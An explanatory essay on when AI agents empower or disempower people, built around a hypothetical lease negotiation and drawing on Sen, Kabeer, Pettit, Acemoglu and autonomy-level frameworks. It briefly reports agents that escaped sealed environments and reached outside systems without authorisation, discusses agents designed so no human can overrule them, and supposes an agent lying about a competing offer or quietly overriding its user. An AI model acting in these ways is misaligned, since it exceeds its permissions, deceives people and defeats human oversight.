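# Human Agency and Machine Agency: When AI Autonomy Empowers People and When It Disempowers Them

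## What agency, autonomy and empowerment mean

Human agency is a person's capacity to set goals they have reason to value and to act effectively on them. Machine agency is an AI system's capacity to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, which does not imply that the system is conscious or morally responsible. AI agents involve both, because a person gives the system a goal and the system plans and acts over several steps to pursue it, usually with software tools. People use AI agents to write code, do research and shop. Organisations also use AI to make decisions about people. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about when these uses of AI give people more power over their lives and when they take power away, partly because they use the terms differently.

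"Autonomy" is the most confusing of the three terms. Cavalli points out in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* that the word now covers both a property that engineers build into machines, and count as progress, and the self-government that people expect of a rational adult. It is safest to give these separate names. Machine autonomy is how far an AI system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Personal autonomy is governing oneself by one's own judgements and values. An engineer can increase machine autonomy by removing a confirmation screen, but whether that helps or harms users' personal autonomy depends on what the screen was for.

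### A lease negotiation

Suppose a tenant's lease is about to run out. She rents one flat from a company that owns several thousand. The company has an AI agent that negotiates its renewals, and she has one too, a cheap subscription on her phone. Each is a principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and each has delegated the bargaining, which means handing over a task while remaining the principal. Overnight the two agents exchange a dozen messages. In the morning her phone shows a new contract at £40 a month below the landlord's opening figure, and she taps to accept. (The case is hypothetical and nothing hangs on the numbers.)

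Empowerment is a gain in a person's real ability to make and carry out choices that matter to them, so the £40 is only weak evidence that the agent empowered her. The landlord's agent may have opened high because its designers expected haggling. Perhaps she cared more about a two-year term than about the rent, and nobody asked. Perhaps she had nowhere else to go and would have signed at any figure. The company may also be able to decline to renew next year for no reason, in which case it could still make her leave despite the discount.

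### Effective action and judgements of one's own

Nobody may have asked the tenant what she wanted, and Philipp Koralus, a professor of philosophy and AI at the University of Oxford, discussed a similar problem in a keynote lecture in January 2026. Koralus used "agency" to mean being able to take effective means to one's ends, which is narrower than full human agency because it leaves out setting goals. He worried that people may lose autonomy as they gain this kind of agency. He argued that people will use AI to keep up with everyone else, and that they become more productive as they involve it in higher-level judgements. Giving a system a high-level goal often works better than micromanaging it, and help with thinking up options seems to have no downside. But at some point the judgement stops being the person's own, a result he called "autocomplete for life".

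Koralus held that autonomy does nothing without agency, and that agency is empty without autonomy. A tenant who knows what she wants but can't get her landlord to answer an email has personal autonomy and no way to use it. Another tenant might have an AI agent that negotiates skilfully for a low rent because its developers assumed that everybody wants one. She is then effective at pursuing somebody else's idea of her interests.

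It is hard to say what makes a judgement one's own, since nobody is free from outside influence. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of a person wholly outside external influence a fantasy. Cavalli also describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the photograph of the face they found most attractive, and researchers then handed them a different one. Most did not notice, and went on to explain a choice they had never made. Cavalli concludes that personal autonomy is a process, comes in degrees, and depends on a person's surroundings. Choosing between photographs in a laboratory is very different from choosing where to live, so the experiment is only weak evidence about leases. But it suggests that people can feel they made a decision they didn't make, so asking the tenant whether the contract felt like her decision would not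 tell us much about whether it was.

Koralus looked for the answer in philosophical conversation. A good question from someone else may change a person's view, and the view remains theirs. But a sophist can ask the same questions, and Koralus thought that no fixed sequence of questions would distinguish a philosopher from a sophist, because the difference lies in whether the questioner is seeking the truth. In the lease example, one agent might ask the tenant about her budget and plans to find out what she wants, while another might ask the same things to steer her to a deal that pays its developer a commission, and the two transcripts could look alike. Koralus also wondered whether AI systems need considerable autonomy themselves to protect ours, since nothing can seek the truth without it. He left that question open, and the lease case probably doesn't require so much. Software that disclosed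 who paid for it and listed the offers it had passed over would give the tenant much of the same protection without having to seek the truth.

### What a person is really able to do

Even if the tenant's judgement is entirely her own, we still need to ask what she can do with it. The most developed account of that comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In his 1979 Tanner Lecture, *Equality of What?*, Sen asked what people who care about equality should want to equalise. He imagined a disabled man who needs costly help to move about. A utilitarian who counts the extra happiness each pound buys may give him nothing, because helping him is expensive. Someone who compares total happiness may also give him nothing, because he is cheerful, or devout, or has learnt to expect little. John Rawls, whose theory of justice dominated the debate, compared people's "primary goods", such as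 rights, income and opportunities, and the man has the same goods as his neighbours. If he still has a claim to help, it must be because he can't get about, which none of these measures counts. Sen called abilities like getting about "basic capabilities".

*The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) gave the terms "functioning" and "capability" their lasting definitions. Functionings are the living conditions that a person can or cannot achieve, and a capability is the ability to achieve them. A capability is therefore what a person is actually able to do or be, as opposed to the resources they hold. In Sen's example, a person grows richer and buys and eats more food, but ends up worse nourished than a poorer neighbour because of a high metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. Later writers call conditions that affect how well a person can turn food into nourishment "conversion factors". *The Capability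 Approach*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts these factors into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions.

The same distinctions apply to the tenant's subscription. Two tenants in different towns could have identical agents. One reads contracts easily, has savings, and lives where the law restricts eviction and six nearby flats are empty. The other works nights, has a bad credit record, and lives in a town where one company owns most of the housing. They have the same resource, but only the first tenant can turn it into the ability to refuse a bad lease. A count of subscriptions would miss this difference.

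Sen also took from Adam Smith the point that appearing in public without shame requires better clothes in a rich society than in a poor one. The same capability therefore costs more as everyone around gets richer. This seems to apply to AI agents too. Once every landlord bargains through software, a tenant may need an agent just to keep the bargaining position she had before, and paying for it would be closer to a living expense than to empowerment. Work on agentic inequality starts from roughly this worry. Agentic inequality means the differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents or from their unequal quality or number.

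Sen acknowledged the limits of his approach. One life is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. In symbols, life *x* is better than life *y* when *xᵢ ≥ yᵢ* for every valuable thing *i*, and *xⱼ > yⱼ* for at least one. Sen called this the dominance partial ordering. It is partial because it can't rank two lives when there is a trade-off between them, such as a lower rent but a shorter lease. Ranking them requires weights, and Sen held that weights for capabilities depend on the society that sets them. Computer scientists have tried to avoid the weights with formal empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.

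In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen (1985) treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, and held that neither can be reduced to the other. *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, an essay in the Indian magazine Frontline, describes the four ways of assessing a person's life that Sen later developed from this distinction. We can consider the person's own well-being or all the goals they have reason to adopt, which can include goals that do nothing for their own well-being. In either case, we can consider what they achieved or what they were free to achieve.

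Suppose the other tenants in the building are withholding rent until the company mends the lift. Our tenant would lose money and sleep by joining them, but she wants to join because the woman on the fifth floor uses a wheelchair. An agent that looks after her well-being will advise against it and quietly renew her lease. This protects her interests but overrides her agency. A good score on a satisfaction survey would not justify what the agent did, because Sen also warned that people adapt to their circumstances. A person who is poor, overworked and ill may have been conditioned to feel content, and Sen denied that contentment makes such a life good.

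### Empowerment and domination

Unlike capability, which describes a person's current situation, empowerment describes a change. The best-known account of that change comes from the social economist Naila Kabeer. In a 1999 article on measuring women's empowerment, she defined it as the expansion of people's ability to make strategic life choices where they had previously been denied that ability. Strategic choices are those that shape the rest of a life, such as how to earn a living, whom to marry and where to live. Kabeer divided the ability to choose into resources, agency and achievements. Resources are the preconditions for choice, such as money, land, skills and the claims one can make on other people. Agency is the process of choosing, which includes defining one's goals, acting on them and bargaining with others. Achievements are the results.

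Kabeer insisted that none of the three means much when measured alone. The £40 is an achievement, but it could have come from the tenant's bargaining or from the landlord's wish to fill the building before winter, and a researcher who recorded only the rent would not know which. Her definition of empowerment is also narrower than some other uses of the word. People who always had plenty of choice may be powerful, but she would not call them empowered, because they were never disempowered. On that reading, the landlord's agent can make the landlord more powerful but can't empower it, however well the agent bargains.

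One of the opening doubts remains. Even if the tenant judged for herself, had real alternatives and got what she wanted, the company may still be able to end her tenancy next year on a whim. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around this kind of exposure. In *Republicanism* (1997), he held that one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it uses that capacity. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master, who may never be given an order but is still unfree, because every day depends on the master's mood.

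Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom as the absence of interference, disagree. They reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost none of it. On their account, an agent that keeps the tenant on good terms with her landlord has made her freer. Pettit's account implies that it has made her dependence more comfortable, and that she would gain more from a law against eviction without cause. The same concern about dependence applies to the firm that runs her agent. If the firm can change at will what the agent does for her, and she can't do without the agent, she now depends on the firm as well as the landlord.

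### What makes software an agent

So far "agent" has meant any software that bargains for someone. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term has no standard definition and that the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on the user's behalf. Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's description emphasizes what the user gets, while Anthropic's emphasizes who controls the steps, and both matter to the tenant. The lack of a standard definition also has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which participants hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

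In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton propose seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees. They think the search for one definition of agency is a mistake. A lease agent negotiating with a landlord, for example, needs representation, the capacity to detect and represent its surroundings (such as the landlord's last offer), its own state, and the actions open to it (such as the replies it could send). It also needs goal-directedness, which means having goals and spending resources on them. Expectation combines these two by putting an expected value on each available reply, and decision-making is selecting and starting one of them. The capacity for planning and self-monitoring lets the agent hold back a concession for the fourth message. Learning is noticing that a reply did not have the expected effect and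 revising the expectation. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton describe each agent as a point in a space of many dimensions rather than by a single score, so two agents can have different profiles without either being "more of an agent". They place a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner at the low end. The larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a spot on the reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current because the best explanation of their movements refers to a task. Current AI agents have much richer profiles, but their operators still supply most of their goals, leaving the software to choose sub-goals and plans.

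Profiles are useful for the lease because we learn little from knowing only that both sides have an agent. The two programs might plan equally well but differ in experience, with the landlord's having learned from ten thousand renewals and the tenant's from none.

### How much the machine does alone

Chai and Railton treat autonomy as one component of agency, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate the two. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for software depends heavily on its tools, and autonomy as the extent to which its designers built it to run without user involvement. A program that runs unattended all day but can only call a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has a browser and a code editor but regularly checks with its user has high agency and low autonomy.

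Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is therefore a design decision. A developer can keep the same model, tools and setting and still choose how much the user does. Engineers have graded automation this way for decades, on a ten-level scale for undersea vehicles and later on the levels for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the role left to the user. This report added the lease examples in the table.

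| Level and user's role | What the user does | In the lease negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request and takes no step without the user's say | The tenant writes to the landlord, and the agent explains a clause when she highlights it |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | The agent gathers local rents and the tenant does the bargaining |
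| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads; may have no way to take over directly | The agent bargains, and stops to ask whether a long term matters more than the rent |
| 4. Approver | Hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential step | The agent presents a finished contract for a yes or no |
| 5. Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent signs |

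The tenant who woke up to a contract and tapped to accept was an approver. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at that level, and they observe that an agent that needs only one easy approval for a risky act is about as dangerous as one that needs none. Still, the scheme is practical, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts its five levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones.

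The proposed way of measuring the levels is weaker, because it confuses how autonomous an agent is designed to be with how skilled it is. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and if it reaches a pass mark it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. An unskilled agent built never to consult anyone would fail when run alone and receive a lower level than its behavior warrants.

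The levels have a larger gap for questions of power, because they measure how much control a principal keeps over its own agent and not what the agent does to anybody else. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be a person or another AI system. The user of the landlord's agent is the landlord. A company that reviews every message before it goes out has a level 1 or 2 agent, and a company that lets the agent run has a level 5 agent. The tenant does not appear on the scale in either case, and she may find the first company much worse to deal with.

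### Whether to call it an agent at all

Some scholars think the vocabulary itself does harm. Isam Faik, who studies digital innovation at Western University's Ivey Business School in Canada, argued this at a conference in April 2026, as reported in Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World*. For Faik, agency involves judging which possible action is better or right. He argues that when people credit a machine with that judgement, they hand it power and shift responsibility onto it, until nobody in particular is accountable. The power then goes to the people behind the machine and the people who control the data. In the lease case, a tenant with a complaint can act on "the company put your rent up" but not on "the agent put your rent up".

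Others reply that calling a machine an agent in the functional sense implies much less than Faik fears. Chai and Railton see little reason to refuse to call a vacuum cleaner an agent, so long as everyone keeps its limits in view. Using the word this way doesn't imply that the machine weighs right and wrong. Feng and colleagues concede in a footnote that artificial agents may be unable to form true intentions, and use "intention" to mean only an impetus for action. On responsibility, Chai and Railton compare AI agents to corporations. A corporation pursues goals and follows or breaks rules without having a unified mind or moral feelings, and the law can fine it, break it up or declare it bankrupt. Chai and Railton suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable in much the same sense.

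The first part of this reply seems right. One can describe how software selects its steps without crediting it with judgement, and a writer who refuses the word "agent" will need another word for the same thing. The comparison with corporations is less reassuring, because a fine works on a corporation that owns something to pay it with, and a lease agent owns nothing. Corporate personality has also long shielded a company's owners from losses, which is the diffusion of blame that worries Faik. Chai and Railton take a similar view, saying that the greatest threat for now may come from how people design, train, use and misuse these systems. If the landlord's agent lies to the tenant about a competing offer, she needs a person or a company that has to answer for the lie. Whether she has one depends on the law of landlord and tenant, not on what the software is called.

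## The case for keeping decisions with people

Having a person make a decision is one way to ensure that somebody answers for it. The economist Daron Acemoglu defends a version of this idea in *Two Models for Agentic AI* (Project Syndicate, 2025), which contrasts "AI as adviser" with "autonomous AI". An adviser gives people recommendations fitted to their circumstances and lets them decide, while an autonomous agent decides and acts in their place. The tenant who taps to accept a finished contract is somewhere near the border between the two, since the decision is formally hers but she did almost none of the deciding.

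Acemoglu argues for keeping decisions with people even though he considers AI capable. In an August interview with Fortune (2026), he said you would need your head in the sand to think that AI is still a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that strings words together without understanding them), and he praised its work on mathematical proofs. Showing that agents decide well therefore doesn't address his concerns, which are what people lose by not deciding and what happens when machines bargain with each other. Other researchers add a separate argument about safety.

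### What people learn by deciding

Acemoglu argued that making decisions and thinking about how they turn out affirms a person's sense of agency and purpose. In his view, much of what people do is discovery rather than calculation of the best option. Suppose the tenant has to choose between a low rent for one year and a higher rent for two. While deciding, she may find out that she wants to stay in the town. An agent couldn't have looked up that preference beforehand because it didn't exist yet. Even if an agent had picked the same lease for her, she would have lost the chance to discover what she wanted.

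This argument seems right about only some decisions. Few people discover anything by renewing their home insurance, and handing that over might free an evening for a choice that matters more. Acemoglu's warning was about a world in which people delegate all their decisions. The argument shows that deciding has value in itself, but not that every decision has enough value to be worth the trouble.

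Acemoglu later developed a related argument about whole communities with Kong and Ozdaglar. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, assumes that good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how leases work, and knowledge of one's own situation. A person who makes an effort to learn gets some of both, and a little of the general knowledge spreads to everyone else. For instance, a tenant who works out what a clause means may explain it on a forum. She does all the work but gets only part of the benefit, so people put too little effort into learning even before AI arrives.

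Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version of the mathematics:

*G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe*

Here *G* is the community's stock of general knowledge and *G′* is the stock in the next period. A share *δ* of the stock goes out of date each period, *e* is people's average effort, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock. The stock stays level when *δG = λe*, so halving effort would eventually halve the stock even if nothing else changed. But effort also pays off less when people have less general knowledge to make sense of what they find, so effort falls further. If people cut their effort sharply enough, and AI recommendations are accurate enough, general knowledge in the original model disappears. The recommendations are then of little use, because nobody understands enough to apply them.

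This is a problem for the adviser model, because the AI in these equations only makes recommendations. People combine them with what they know and decide for themselves, so the damage comes from good advice. Leaving the final choice with the tenant doesn't protect the forum, though it may preserve her sense of purpose.

The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a two-phase remedy that starts with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI and continues with a permanent cap on its accuracy. Asking a tenant facing eviction to take deliberately worse advice for the sake of public knowledge is asking a lot. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as well-run forums and open repositories, are a more attractive remedy. In the paper's model, they always raise welfare and make collapse less likely.

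How worried we should be depends on how much people cut their effort as AI gets more accurate, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the paper never estimates this. They also note that people may put the effort they save into harder problems, which would add to general knowledge. The best evidence for concern is a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But some of that reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. The collapse result is a reason to measure effort, but it is too early to impose caps because of it.

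The design of the AI adviser probably matters as well. In slides for a council of science advisers (White House, 2023), Acemoglu suggested that language models should give reliability scores and sources and let people question their reasoning. A tenant who can ask why a lease clause is risky learns more than one who is only told whether the clause is acceptable.

### Bargaining with a machine that will not back down

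Acemoglu thought the difference between acting for oneself and having an agent act mattered most in bargaining. He imagined a buyer known for refusing any price above the lowest feasible one. A seller with no other customers may have to accept that price. Such buyers are rare, he argued, because a bad reputation is harmful and most people have neither the nerve nor the wish to bargain this way. But a developer can train an AI agent to do it every time.

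He compared the result to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. We can model the lease the same way. Suppose the tenant would pay up to £1,100 a month to avoid moving, and the landlord would accept as little as £900 to avoid looking for someone new. Any rent in between leaves both better off, so they have £200 a month to divide. Each agent can yield or hold out. If both yield, they settle at £1,000. If only one yields, the other gets £180 of the £200. If neither yields, there is no lease. The table gives the tenant's monthly gain first and the landlord's second.

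| | Landlord's agent yields | Landlord's agent holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant's agent yields** | £100, £100 | £20, £180 |
| **Tenant's agent holds out** | £180, £20 | £0, £0 |

An agent does better to yield if its opponent will hold out, because it gets £20 instead of nothing, but to hold out if its opponent will yield, because it gets £180 instead of £100. Each agent therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never yield.

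In the car version, a driver can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. The landlord can do the same by using an agent that can't go below £1,080 and that nobody in the office can overrule until the lease has run out. The tenant signs because her choice is now between £20 and nothing.

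Giving the tenant an equally stubborn agent doesn't restore the £1,000 deal. If both sides commit before either learns what the other has done, there is no lease and both get nothing. If neither can commit, and each only keeps the other unsure whether it will yield, then in equilibrium each agent holds out 80% of the time. In 64% of negotiations both hold out and there is no lease. Each side averages £36 whether it holds out or yields, when it could have had £100. This is why Acemoglu denied that equal access to such agents would solve the problem, and expected "war-of-attrition" bargaining instead.

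The argument depends on the other side believing the commitment. *Conditional Recall* notes that even inspecting an agent's code may not settle this, since its owner can change the code afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes, more worryingly, that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. A landlord who wants to drive a hard bargain therefore has a reason to remove the human, while everyone else has a reason to want one there, because the agent's threat is weaker if a manager can overrule it.

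Still, people could refuse to negotiate before AI. Supermarkets don't haggle, and a landlord can commit to a rent by using a letting clerk who has no authority to lower it. Acemoglu's example was trade between companies, where prices are often negotiable, but consumers and tenants already get many take-it-or-leave-it offers. For them, AI agents would mostly extend an old practice.

Commitments can also help both sides. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that when one party gives up the power to make certain threats, others may cooperate more. A landlord who made a binding promise not to raise the rent for five years might get a tenant who is willing to repaint the kitchen. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than directly, probably because they had chosen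 their strategy beforehand and couldn't react angrily to the other side's moves. A company that programs its agent for profit may not behave like a laboratory volunteer, but the finding is evidence against the idea that delegation always makes bargaining harsher.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, sometimes as landlord and tenant. Agents told to be warm reached more deals, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more overall because fewer of their talks broke down. When the two sides did reach a deal, though, dominant agents got more out of it and warm agents got less. The contest also scored agents on the impression they left, which rewarded good manners. The agents ran on a small language model and had no apparent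 way to prove that they couldn't back down, so the contest didn't test Acemoglu's example of a driver who never swerves.

Even if he is right about such agents, a tenant can't protect herself by making her own decisions. If the landlord's agent can't yield, she will have to give way. The commitment argument supports a rule that binds the landlord too, but it gives her little reason to adopt the adviser model if the landlord doesn't.

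### How risk grows with each grant of control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping decisions with people on safety grounds. The four researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, grade systems by how much control the AI model has over how a program runs, whereas Feng and colleagues graded them by the user's role. They claim that risks to people rise with each step up their scale. The last column of the table gives their account of what happens when a system gets its facts wrong.

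| Level | What the model controls | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program just shows its output | People can easily check and correct it |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | A wrong but reversible action, with a clear record |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to feed into it | A visible failure, which may take an expert to fix |
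| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Errors build on one another and become hard to spot |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including writing and running new code | Action on fictions that nobody can check or correct |

The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If it has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it gets twenty in a row right only about 36% of the time. Access adds further risks. An agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop could also empty the account. Mitchell and colleagues draw their line below the top level because agents at that level write and run their own code, which may create a breach that developers never foresaw. At lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting strangers, for example.

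Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking one warning system against another. They conclude that humans should always keep some control, and they prefer "semi-autonomous" systems to a ban on agents.

Their evidence is weaker than the confident title suggests. They collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, surveys and news, and reasoned about how each level of autonomy would affect fourteen values, such as privacy and accuracy, but they did not count accidents. They acknowledge that some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, also rise with autonomy, so the risks alone aren't enough to decide how much autonomy to allow.

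The top level is also ambiguous. In the text, it means running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. A programming assistant that writes and tests code inside a sealed environment fits only the second description. Sealing the environment does not reliably make the top level safe, because such seals have already failed. In 2026, developers disclosed that their own agents had reached outside systems without authorisation.

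Another weakness is that a system's level of autonomy may not match the danger it poses. A router that sends emergency calls to the wrong queue could kill someone, even though it has less autonomy than a multi-step agent that plans a picnic, whose mistakes would do little harm.

### Objections to leaving the decision with people

Advice is most useful to people who have the time to read it, the skill to judge it and the confidence to act on it. The tenant who works nights may have none of these. If her agent can only advise, she may let the lease renew at whatever price the company sets. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that even experts such as radiologists often misread AI recommendations.

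Some evidence counts against this worry. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI assistance helped customer-support staff, especially the least experienced. But those workers were paid for their time, and the tenant has little time to spare. A better reply is that the adviser model requires people to make the decisions but lets agents do the work. The tenant's agent can look up local rents, chase unanswered emails and bring her two offers, and choosing between them takes her five minutes. This won't satisfy someone who would rather hand over the whole matter, and she has a fair complaint if a rule forbids it.

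The phrase "human control" is also ambiguous about which human has control. A landlord can keep close control of its own AI agent, as at the lowest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels, without helping the tenant. Similarly, a supervisor can approve every shift that software proposes without helping the worker, and a state can keep the final decision on benefits without helping the claimant.

Defenders can reply that a person with discretion can make exceptions. A manager at the landlord's company might learn that the tenant has just come out of hospital and give her another month, which an agent built never to yield would not do. This discretion is a real advantage, but it is also close to what Pettit meant by domination, because the manager is free to refuse her. People subject to a decision gain more from human control when whoever decides has to give reasons and someone else can overturn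 the result, which is what laws on human oversight try to secure. The learning argument is a reason to let the tenant, rather than the manager, choose her home where possible, because she can find out what she wants by choosing and the manager can't find that out for her.

Finally, some work is too fast or too long for anyone to approve each step. Competition pushes firms towards trading software that acts much faster than the people overseeing it. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. People can still set limits beforehand for the software to act within, such as automatic pauses like that day's trading halt, or a return to an earlier strategy when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold.

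### Matching limits to stakes and reversibility

These replies point towards limits that depend on what an agent is about to do. As a rough rule, the agent should stop and ask when

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that it is about to make a mistake that the person would catch, *L* is the loss that nobody could undo afterwards, and *c* is the cost of interrupting. Comparing rents needs no approval, because *L* is close to zero. Signing at £1,080 when £1,000 was available costs the tenant £960 over a year, so even a 1% chance of that mistake is worth £9.60 to her, which is more than most people would pay to avoid one question. With nuclear weapons, *L* is so large that a tiny *p* is enough to require a person.

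The rule also applies to steps that look harmless. Telling the landlord that she would pay £1,100 if she had to takes only one message, but her agent can't withdraw it, and the company would then have little reason to accept £1,000. The rule also suggests that governments can make delegation safer without changing the software. If tenants had a fortnight to withdraw from a new lease, *L* would fall, and letting an agent sign would be less risky. The drawback is that reversible agreements make weaker commitments, so promises become less reliable, although threats also lose some of their force, which is welcome.

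Someone still has to estimate *p* and decide whose losses count in *L*. A landlord setting limits for its own agent will naturally count its own. The rule also leaves out the learning argument almost entirely. It would hand over small, correctable decisions first, and those are the safest ones for people to learn from. A nineteen-year-old who rents a room for a month can choose badly, discover that she can't stand noise, and move. If an agent picks her rooms until she is thirty, the first home she chooses herself may be one she buys with a mortgage, which is harder to leave.

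## The case for letting AI agents act on people's behalf

A rich tenant can have a solicitor read her lease, an accountant work out what she can afford, and an assistant chase the landlord's office. Hardly anyone thinks this diminishes her agency, since she sets the goals and gets more done than she could alone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants.

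If they are right, we should compare delegating with what people would otherwise do, and often they wouldn't decide carefully. An agent much worse than a solicitor could still help the tenant who works nights if she would otherwise let her lease renew without reading it. A rule against machine delegates wouldn't end delegation, because people who can afford human delegates would keep them. This is probably the best argument for AI agents, but it assumes that software can be a delegate in the way a solicitor is. A solicitor owes her client duties, carries insurance and can lose the right to practise.

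### Why delegation needs some machine autonomy

A tenant who tells an AI agent to "get my deposit back" gives it a goal without specifying the steps. She could tell it to send a particular letter instead, but only if she already knew that a letter was the right step. The right steps depend on what the landlord does. If he claims that she damaged the carpet, she needs the inventory from the day she moved in, and if he ignores her, she needs to know who settles disputes. If he could answer each message in three ways, five exchanges could unfold in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and nobody writes out instructions for all of them. She therefore has to supervise every step or let the agent choose some of them.

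The people who know least about a task have the most to gain from machine autonomy, but they are also the least able to notice when the agent chooses badly. Developers usually respond by restricting certain actions. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, asks for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase but does "low-risk" tasks without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. This gives the user control over the steps most likely to hurt her, if she and Meta agree on which tasks are low-risk.

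### Claiming benefits

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan study administrative burden, the costs people bear when they deal with the state. The Regulatory Review's *Identifying and Reducing Burdens in Administrative Processes* (2024), which they wrote with a colleague, divides these into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A claimant has to find out that a benefit exists and whether she qualifies, then fill in forms and supply documents. She may feel stress or shame throughout. In Sen's terms, the burden affects how well people convert a legal entitlement into food or medical care.

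Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* puts the assistance that low-income American families left unclaimed in 2022 at $228 billion. When the United States resumed checking who qualified for Medicaid, its health insurance programme for people on low incomes, 17 million people lost coverage over paperwork, according to Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits*. Propel makes software for claimants, so it has an interest in the answer, and some of those people may no longer have qualified. Still, an agent that noticed the renewal letter and filed the form on time could have kept many of the others insured.

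Agents seem likely to help people most with learning and complying with programme rules. Programmes often define the same thing differently in their eligibility rules, and software can check all the definitions at once. The psychological burden may only change form. A claimant who avoids a humiliating interview may instead worry that the agent misreported her income, because the benefits office will hold her responsible if it did.

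It also matters whom the agent works for. The assistant that Digital Government Hub describes fills in applications on behalf of social workers. Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI* points out that administrators also have to control costs and collect evidence, whereas claimants want to get and keep their benefits with little hassle. If it is unclear whether a claimant's lodger counts as part of her household, she wants someone to argue for the reading that favours her, which a benefits office's agent has no reason to do.

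Some burdens are also deliberate. According to Blue Gray Matters' *The agent at your kitchen table*, Herd and Moynihan's 2019 book described burden as a tool of exclusion, by design or by indifference. An office that wants fewer successful claims can respond to better applications by demanding more evidence, which would hurt claimants without agents most. Simplifying the form or enrolling people automatically would help everyone, so claimants' agents are a second-best remedy where governments won't do either.

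### Searching, switching and bargaining

Many people could pay less for insurance or broadband if they spent an evening on it, and companies profit because they don't. Agents make shopping around easier. Azhar's *Your agent, whose interests?* (2026) reports that a user asked Meta's agent, Muse, to claim compensation for a delayed flight and had $250 of credit five minutes later. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* repeats Meta's claim that Muse negotiated a cable bill down by $85 a month. Both are anecdotes, and the second comes from the company selling the product, but they show the kind of small sums that most people give up on pursuing.

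Séb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes a much more ambitious argument. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle conflicts over things like pollution through private deals if transaction costs were low. These are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, and they are usually too high. Krier thinks personal agents could remove most of them.

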